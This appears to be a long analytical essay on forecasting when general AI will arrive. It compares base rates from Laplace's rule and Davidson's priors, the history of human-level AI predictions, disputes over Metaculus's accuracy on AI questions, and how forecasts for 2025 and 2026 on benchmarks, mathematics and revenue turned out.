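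One objection is that the start date is still arbitrary, since people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began. Starting in 5000 BC, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowers the chance of general AI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Davidson replied that a year in the ancient world should count as a fraction of a trial because it contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance rose to between 4% and 5%. The start date also matters less when the first-trial probability is low, since failures then change the estimate less.

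This is a good answer about the start date, but it makes the first-trial probability the arbitrary choice instead. Changing that probability from 1/100 to 1/1000 cuts the result from 8.9% to 1.5%. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, objected that there was never a clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson's defence is that the model doesn't need trials, because it amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require. That is mathematically true, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

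For the weakly general AI question, the definition is a bigger problem. Davidson's AGI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply, which is much harder than passing four tests. He lists as a weakness that his inputs would barely change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet. He also deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made the model's near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low.

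### Past predictions of human-level AI

In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine with a baby's intelligence could be raised to Newton's level and then set to designing better machines. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to about 1994, give or take ten years, which increased his estimate of the time remaining from 16 years to 24.

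Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their original sources and found that later writers had often exaggerated the hype. Simon also said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant a fully human-level machine. The most notorious prediction, which may be made up, appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

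The usual source for a base rate is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which draws on 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Expert predictions were often 50 years apart. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also tested whether people predict AI just in time to save their own lives, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

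The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, where "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article was counted as an expert.

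Armstrong then recalculated the figures by the forecasters' field. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years remains, but it is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

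The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler fault, which is that failed predictions are disproportionately short-range. If one person in 1990 predicted AI in five years and another predicted it in fifty, only the first prediction could have failed by 2012, however poorly reasoned the second was. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that if the failed predictions still resemble the whole collection, recent predictions must differ from old ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. However, a direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 did find them similar, so the old methods may well have persisted.

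The collection is also small and lopsided. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned set came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to give one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

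AI researchers as a group have not always predicted that AI was 20 years away. In a 1972 survey, Donald Michie asked more than sixty British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, and 42% said more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median answer of 50 years was later than in almost every survey since.

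The failed predictions in the 2012 study don't provide an independent base rate. All 15 that had come due had failed, so Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%. But as long as nobody has built human-level AI, every prediction that has come due must have failed, however careful it was. The 15 failures are therefore a single observation, which the count of years since 1956 already includes.

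The pattern of predicting that general AI is "fifteen to twenty-five years away" is more useful as a warning sign than as a base rate, and forecasts on the weakly general AI question no longer follow it. The crowd's median was 21 years away in early 2022 and just over one year away by July 2026.

### How often deadline questions resolve Yes

Most deadline questions resolve No. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that historically about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved Yes, and that Metaculus annuls about 8%. Of the 1,499 questions they had AI agents write from news articles and company forecasts, 29.1% resolved Yes.

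The share varies with the sample. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, it was 11% for questions from Polymarket, 18% for Manifold and 15% for Metaculus. The Metaculus figure is three questions out of 20, which is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 38%.

In an early count of Metaculus AI questions that asked whether a development would happen by a certain date, 11 of 41 (27%) resolved that it had. Their median length was only 77 days. In a set that ran to March 2023, about 37% of AI questions resolved Yes. With so few questions, neither figure is clearly different from 30%. The category is also broad, covering laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI can do. Metaculus has said that the best reference class for its track record is an open question.

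These shares depend heavily on what people choose to ask. If a writer posts four questions asking whether an AI will do something before 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, and an AI first does it in the summer of 2029, three of the four resolve No and the base rate is 25%. If the writer had used only the last deadline, the base rate would have been 100%.

Base rates also depend on the period in which they are measured. Dubrawski, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a rough count that Aguirre made in July 2020, in which 54% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had resolved Yes since the start of March, when the pandemic was spreading. Assuming that things will mostly stay the same works well in stable periods, but 2026 has not been one for AI.

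### Tests that AI has already passed

People who expect general AI soon often point to the tests that AI has passed. Specially trained models reached 90% on Levesque's original Winograd schemas eight years after he proposed them, and GPT-4 reached the required SAT score three years after Aguirre set it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems designed for top human experts.

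A list like this is easy to bias, because people remember a test when a machine passes it. The Loebner silver medal, for example, went unclaimed for almost three decades and rarely appears on such lists. A base rate requires a set of tests chosen without regard to which ones AI would solve, with the failures included.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was 9%. Only 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, and counting only those lowers the rate to 6%. The released papers alone don't show that the model failed on more than 3,600 other problems. Still, it is remarkable that a single model produced these results across most areas of mathematics, working for about three hours on each success.

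The other set comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. This was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four.

At Davidson's rate of 1 in 170 per year, about 0.3 solutions would have been expected among 100 problems in six months. The actual number was roughly a hundred times higher. His figure was a fair summary of how quickly people used to solve conjectures, but any forecaster who relied on it at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong by the end of the year. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule, and guessed from its age that a proof probably wasn't close. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of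 Anthropic proved it with the company's internal Claude models.

If the recent pace continued, a problem on djbinder's list would have a 54% chance of being solved within a year, since 1 − 0.68² ≈ 0.54. This rate does not apply directly to general AI, because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check and AI companies have worked hard on famous problems for the prestige of solving them. A system must also pass all four of Aguirre's tests. If two remained and each had an independent 54% chance of being passed within a year, the chance of passing both in that time would be 29%.

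### Four answers for the end of 2026

The table compares the starting probabilities. The last column applies if nothing had qualified by 5 December, with each day counted as a trial for Laplace's rule.

| Reference class | Chance during all of 2026 | Chance from 5 to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Years of research since 1956, by Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, since 2012 | 6% | 0.5% |
| The same, since Aguirre wrote the four tests in 2020 | 13% | 1% |
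| Davidson's range, using calendar years since 1956 | 0.1% to 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Past predictions of human-level AI | 6% | 6% |
| Deadline questions on Metaculus | About 30% | About 30% |
| A famous mathematics problem, at the pace of 1992 to 2025 | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| A famous mathematics problem, at the pace of late 2026 | 54% | 5% |

The rates for past predictions and deadline questions are the same across the columns because they don't account for how much time is left. A 30% chance might be a sensible starting point for a typical question that runs for several months, but it makes no sense for an unscheduled event with 26 days left to happen.

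A forecaster should then adjust the base rate for current evidence. The standard method is to convert the probability to odds and multiply by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. Suppose, for illustration, that someone at the start of 2026 put this multiplier at 20. The 1.4% from the 1956 count is odds of 1 to 71, which become 20 to 71, or 22%. The 6% from the 2012 count is odds of 1 to 15, which become 20 to 15, or 57%. Even with strong evidence, people who chose different start dates would still reach very different probabilities.

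Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. The main reason to start in 2012 is that neural networks have worked so well since then. A forecaster who picks that date and then multiplies by 20 for the same reason has raised the estimate twice for one fact. Similarly, the recent pace in mathematics already reflects how good the 2026 models are, so adjusting that pace upward for their quality would count it twice. It is safer to pick a reference class that one could have justified before the recent news, or to use the news to pick the class and then leave it out of the adjustment.

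For AGI in Davidson's sense, the evidence in 2026 of what models can and can't yet do should outweigh the many years that have passed without AGI. Someone who had never seen an AI system would base a forecast on those years alone, but today's forecasters have seen them. The direct evidence is far more informative, even though people disagree about how to interpret it.

The weakly general AI question also depends on somebody running the tests, and better models have done little to make that happen, so the count from 2020 is the most relevant row for the final weeks of the year. It gives a 1% chance, fairly close to the under 3% implied by the crowd's curve. Neither figure includes the chance of a later ruling that GPT-6 Astra had already qualified in September.

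## The record of Metaculus on questions about AI

A forecaster who finds these base rates too arbitrary could rely on the Metaculus crowd instead, if it has done well on earlier questions about AI. In 2023 an outside analyst and Metaculus staff disagreed about whether it had. Most of the yes-or-no questions in that dispute ran for less than a year, and nobody seems to have published newer scores for AI questions alone.

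### The charge that forecasts were close to chance

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, was the first to examine the record, in July 2021. He collected all 259 questions in Metaculus's AI categories and took the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Later forecasts would have made the crowd look more accurate, because the answer is often obvious by the end.

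Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.203 on these, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. That is almost exactly the score the crowd should have expected if its probabilities were right, although errors can cancel out in an average. The crowd's probabilities added up to 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Dillon took this as evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, but called it weak, partly because a slow year for AI can affect many questions at once.

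A forecaster who had predicted 27% on every question would have scored 0.196 and narrowly beaten the crowd, but nobody knew in advance that 27% of the events would happen.

The forecasts on the 16 numerical questions had a clearer fault. If they had been well calibrated, the middle 50% of each forecast distribution would have contained the answer about eight times, but it did so only twice. Calibrated forecasts would have so few hits by chance about once in 500 tries. Half of the answers showed faster progress than forecast and half showed slower, so the forecasters were overconfident but not biased toward either faster or slower progress. Both hits were on questions about how many research papers would appear, for which extending the recent trend gives a fairly accurate forecast.

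In March 2023, Vasco Grilo said the crowd was close to chance on AI questions, citing scores from Metaculus's public track record page, where lower is better. Averaged over each question's whole life, the community prediction scored 0.126 across all topics but 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Predicting 37% every time, the share of AI questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.232. His criticism didn't apply to Metaculus's other combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. That forecast scored 0.168.

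In April, Grilo's *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* widened the sample to 64 questions from all the AI categories. The community prediction's score improved to 0.210 and the weighted forecast's to 0.160. As a baseline, he applied Laplace's rule to the similar questions that had already resolved when each new one opened, which scored 0.248 on the 56 questions where he could calculate it.

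Grilo also translated the scores into probabilities. A forecaster who gives 54% to the correct answer every time scores 0.210, and one who gives 64% scores 0.127, the community's score for all topics. He thought that replacing 50% with 54% would rarely change a decision, although the gain on an individual question could be much larger.

### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) replied at the end of May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. Its staff scored 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. They chose the AI categories slightly differently from Grilo, so their 64 questions may not be quite the same as his.

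| Questions | Community prediction | Weighted forecast | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| 88 numerical (continuous ranked probability score) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The staff first argued that the score of 0.237 came from only some of the AI questions. They were right, and Grilo's own April figure matches theirs. They also argued that a score of 0.207 can come from hard questions as well as poor forecasting. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than 0.207 on any event with a probability between about 29% and 71%.

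The choice of baseline matters more than either point. A constant forecast of 50% is easy to beat, because about 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, and forecasting 30% on every such question gives a Brier score of 0.21. If the AI questions had resolved No that often, the community prediction would have had almost no advantage over a constant forecast. Against a baseline using the 37% share in Grilo's first sample, its advantage is modest. The weighted forecast comfortably beats all these baselines.

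The community prediction did much better on the numerical questions. Its score was 44% lower than the naive baseline's, compared with 17% lower on the yes-or-no questions. The second row uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole probability curve. A forecast of next year's best benchmark result, for instance, implies a probability that the result will be below 50, another that it will be below 51, and so on. The score averages the Brier scores of all these implied forecasts across the permitted range. The naive baseline spreads its probability evenly over that range.

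Some of that advantage is easy to get. If a question allows any answer from 0 to 100 and the current figure is 60, a forecaster can beat an even spread just by guessing near 60. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the three Metaculus staff members who wrote the reply, added in the discussion below it that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. The weighted forecast pushed the crowd's view further in the same direction, an error that the logarithmic score penalizes especially heavily.

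### A simulation of a perfect crowd

Metaculus then tested whether 0.207 was a worse score than a perfectly calibrated crowd should get. The simulation works like this:

1. For each of the 64 questions, take the average community prediction and assume it is the true probability.
2. Draw a random Yes or No for each question with that probability, independently of the others.
3. Calculate the Brier score of the community's forecasts against these invented outcomes.
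4. Repeat many times, and count how often the score is worse than 0.207.

The answer was nearly a quarter of the time.

A simplified version shows why it happens so often. Imagine a crowd that says either 25% or 75% on every question, and call it a miss when the less likely outcome occurs. A miss adds 0.5625 to the total and a hit adds 0.0625, so with *k* misses the score is

$$\frac{0.5625k + 0.0625(64-k)}{64} = 0.0625 + \frac{k}{128}$$

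A calibrated crowd would miss 16 of the 64 questions on average, for a good score of 0.188. There is about a 23% chance that it would miss at least 19, which would make its score worse than 0.207, and critics would call that poor.

So the score is compatible with good calibration. Metaculus also argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. That doesn't follow, because a crowd that knew nothing and always said 50% would pass the same test. The simulation tests whether forecasters stated their uncertainty accurately, whereas Grilo's complaint was that they were so uncertain.

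The simplified version also answers that complaint better. If the crowd's forecasts of 25% and 75% were unrelated to the outcomes, the expected result would be 32 misses and a score of 0.313. A crowd whose forecasts are often far from 50% usually can't score 0.207 without knowing something about the questions.

In the simulation, 64 questions are also too few to reliably detect fairly serious faults. Suppose events the crowd gives a 75% chance happen only 65% of the time, and events it gives a 25% chance happen 35% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, an analyst would need at least 23 misses to reject perfect calibration, and this overconfident crowd would have that many only about half the time. If the outcomes are correlated, as Dillon suspected, the 64 questions contain less information than 64 independent ones would.

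### Accuracy months and years ahead

In the discussion of his March analysis, Grilo broke the scores down by how long before resolution people had made their forecasts.

| Time before resolution | AI: community prediction | AI: weighted forecast | AI questions | All topics: community prediction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 | 0.092 | 1,710 |
| 1 month | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 | 0.112 | 1,463 |
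| 6 months | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 | 0.127 | 777 |
| 1 year | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 | 0.145 | 334 |
| 3 years | 0.292 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.133 | 57 |
| 5 years | None | None | 0 | 0.278 | 8 |

A year before resolution, the community prediction on AI questions scored slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. This looks like the most damaging result in the dispute, because forecasts of general AI are made at least that far ahead. But it comes from only 13 questions. If one 90% forecast that came true had failed, the average score would have worsened by 0.06, which is more than the difference between the scores at resolution and a year earlier.

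The rows also cover different questions. A question that ran for three months can't appear in the one-year row, so the rows for longer horizons include only longer-running questions. The weighted forecast apparently did better a year ahead (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). Forecasts don't normally become less accurate as resolution approaches, so the 13 long-running questions were probably easier for that method than the other 33.

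The same problem affects the scores for all topics, which hardly change between one year and three. Grilo pointed out that long-running questions tend to resolve "No" more often, and that this makes a low score easier to get.

The large gap in accuracy between the two combined forecasts is harder to dismiss, since both methods were tested on the same questions at every length of time before the outcome. On the only AI question that could be scored three years ahead, the community prediction was off by 54 percentage points and the weighted forecast by eight. One question is too few to support a conclusion, but the weighted forecast was also more accurate on the sets of 13, 21, 40 and 46 questions, although these sets overlap. The dates that newspapers quote for general AI come from the community prediction.

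### A tournament with prize money

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. These covered figures such as benchmark scores, the price of computing power, the number of papers in a field, and the stock market value of technology companies.

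Prieto found no overall bias in the weighted forecasts at the time each question closed, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. Some of the errors on computing power occurred because demand from cryptocurrency miners and pandemic supply disruptions made graphics chips expensive.

This complicates Dillon's finding that forecasters expected too much. They may have overestimated the chance that particular events would happen by a deadline while underestimating how high scores would go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar underestimates from other groups, with superforecasters and experts both giving low odds to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

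Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on questions about AI. Its forecasts on these questions averaged 0.70 on a base-2 logarithmic score, where an even spread over the permitted range gets zero. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. An average of 0.70 means that the forecast typically put 1.6 times as much probability density on the right answer as an even spread would, while 2.17 means 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the even spread.

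Mühlbacher objected to both comparisons in the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He argued that a very good forecaster can have a success rate of 70%, using two dice as an example. A perfect forecast of their total gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than an even spread does, so it beats the even spread only two times in three. He also thought it unfair to compare the average of 0.70 with the rest of the site, because many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

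Prieto accepted that the closing dates were an important caveat. He thought there was an 80% chance that Metaculus had really underestimated progress on benchmarks, but he expected forecasters to have learned from the error. Metaculus opened a question about whether the bias would continue.

More encouragingly for long-range forecasts, scores were no worse when the answer was about two years away than when it was less than a year away. But those questions were about quantities that people could already measure, so they were very different from questions about when somebody will announce general AI.

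### What has changed since 2023

The Metaculus community's record across all topics still looks strong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the community with three language models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The community scored 0.084 and the best model, a version of Claude, scored 0.161, where lower is better. On a cleaner set of 414 questions, the scores were 0.100 and 0.212.

A change in when forecasts are scored can account for most of the apparent improvement from 0.126 in March 2023 to 0.084. Grilo got the 2023 score by averaging over each question's life. Scoring the forecasts at resolution, which was the default on Metaculus's track record page, would have given 0.092. Neither 2026 figure is specific to AI.

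Metaculus has put much of its effort into measuring how well AI systems forecast. Its review *AI forecasting in 2026* draws on 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, which compare bots with people on a wide range of topics. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored 20 points per question below a team of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pro Forecasters still ranked above every individual bot.

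This affects how to interpret the old record because today's forecasters can ask these systems for help. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. A crowd with much better assistants may well forecast AI more accurately than the 2023 crowd did, but that is unknown until somebody scores it on AI questions. The 2023 figures are best read as describing a smaller, unaided crowd when AI was far less capable.

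### Whether the record applies to general AI

These scores don't cover the forecasts that interest most readers, because neither of the questions about the date of general AI has resolved yet. As of March 2023, Metaculus had only eight yes-or-no questions, across all topics, with community forecasts from five years before resolution that could be scored. Those forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have.

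Waiting for the date questions to resolve wouldn't immediately fix this, because the first to resolve are those where the event came early. By July 2021, seven of the 41 date questions about AI had resolved, six of them before the crowd's median. An analyst who looked only at those seven would conclude that AI milestones tend to arrive earlier than the crowd expects.

Dillon avoided this problem by including the questions that were still open. For 11 of the 41, the crowd had put at least a 25% chance on the event having happened by then. The forecasts implied that about 6 to 8.5 of these 11 would have resolved, depending on where each forecast fell within its range, but four had. Commenters on one of the open questions argued that it should have resolved too, which would make five. This suggests that the crowd expected milestones too early, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions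 suggest. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 11 old forecasts, but it is the closest thing to a record on questions of this type.

People who would apply the record to forecasts of general AI can point out that the platform, the method of combining forecasts and many of the forecasters are the same. The shorter-term questions also cover factors that affect when general AI might arrive, such as access to hardware and funding for AI companies. A forecaster who is badly wrong about those is unlikely to be right about general AI, except by luck.

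Metaculus itself made this argument, but added that such knowledge might not be enough, and that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular AI question. Forecasters learn from their mistakes on short-term questions within months, but they have had no result to learn from on the weakly general AI question.

Similar doubts apply to AI forecasters, even though they now do so well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers how quickly their success declines on less conventional questions an open problem. Good Judgment objects, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the resolved questions on a leading test of AI forecasters are mostly short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones are still pending. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this point, but the same limitation applies to the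 Metaculus record.

The arguments against extending the record to the question about weakly general AI seem stronger. A Brier score of 0.207 on short questions is mild evidence that the crowd knows something about AI, but it is very little evidence that September 2027 is a good median for a system that must pass four unusual tests. Forecasters' past mistakes may be more relevant than their score. Dillon noticed that they were sometimes wrong because nobody had attempted a task, and in one case because a result met the technical requirements but its creators hadn't submitted it to a journal, as the question required. Anyone forecasting the weakly general AI question has to allow for both problems.

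## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of when general AI will arrive, but many narrower predictions about AI had deadlines in 2025 or 2026. Forecasters who follow AI closely were roughly right about most benchmarks in 2025. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics, and most underestimated revenue. People who expected AI to replace workers by now were wrong.

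### Who forecast, and how they did

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. They predicted scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey therefore mostly tested people who already expected rapid progress.

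In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Since the summer of 2025, the institute has run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. A separate survey in December 2024 covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

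Some individuals also wrote down predictions precise enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, made ten for 2026. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed his own forecasts and other people's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development.

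The table gives the main results. Group forecasts are medians, and revenue is annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% |
| The same, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 |
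| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same, end of 2026 | Todd, from August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
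| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Year when AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
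| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% |

### Benchmarks

The AI Digest crowd was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Errors in both directions are a good sign, but five benchmarks that tend to rise together provide little evidence about bias.

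The FrontierMath result overstates the forecasters' skill. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%, already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast after the announcement, when more than half of the eventual gain had already happened. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been at least 16 points too low.

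Some forecasters also started from too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They added a year of progress to the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, a score AI Digest didn't count because the model had five attempts at each problem. *AI 2027* started from 72% too, and expected a gain of 13 points by mid-2025. The actual gain was 2.5 points, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

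AI Digest ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. The questions run to the end of the year, so its forecasts have no final scores yet.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to look further ahead and did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI went on to achieve. On MATH, a set of competition problems, experts had given 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions that the general AI question also uses, they had given 25% and 7.2%. For QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the figures were 43.5% and 20.1%. With the olympiad from the table, the experts' advantage comes to

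$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

The four results clearly weren't independent, since improvements in language models led to all of them. If we treat them as one surprise, someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise those odds to 65 to 1.

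The experts may also have done better because they expected rapid progress in their own field. On climate technology, that optimism made experts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

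The same tournament asked when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar reports medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, from about 57 people. When those forecasts closed in October 2022, the Metaculus median for the weakly general AI question was 2028. The tournament's tests are harder, but that hardly explains the three-decade gap between superforecasters and Metaculus. Superforecasters also predicted the slowest progress of any group on the benchmarks that have since resolved.

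The institute's current panel has underestimated progress over much shorter periods. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, its members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's year-end median.

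The experts' figure implies that they expected time horizons to double about every seven months:

$$\frac{8.4\text{ months}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)}\approx 7.1\text{ months}$$

That was close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. The pace had been faster since 2024, and it stayed faster. Cotra allowed for some of this in a January 2026 forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered that forecast clearly too low.

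Forecasts for programming contests were also too low. In the panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was well above the average answer, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

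### Mathematics

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take almost 30 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI released an AI proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

A median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. Someone with a median of 2054 could reasonably have put 10% on the first few years. Todd's forecast is easier to judge because he gave a probability, 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

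A few people expected something like this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called that "pure fantasy". OpenAI's proof came about 14 months after Schmidt's prediction, so his forecast was a little early but much closer than the researchers' forecasts.

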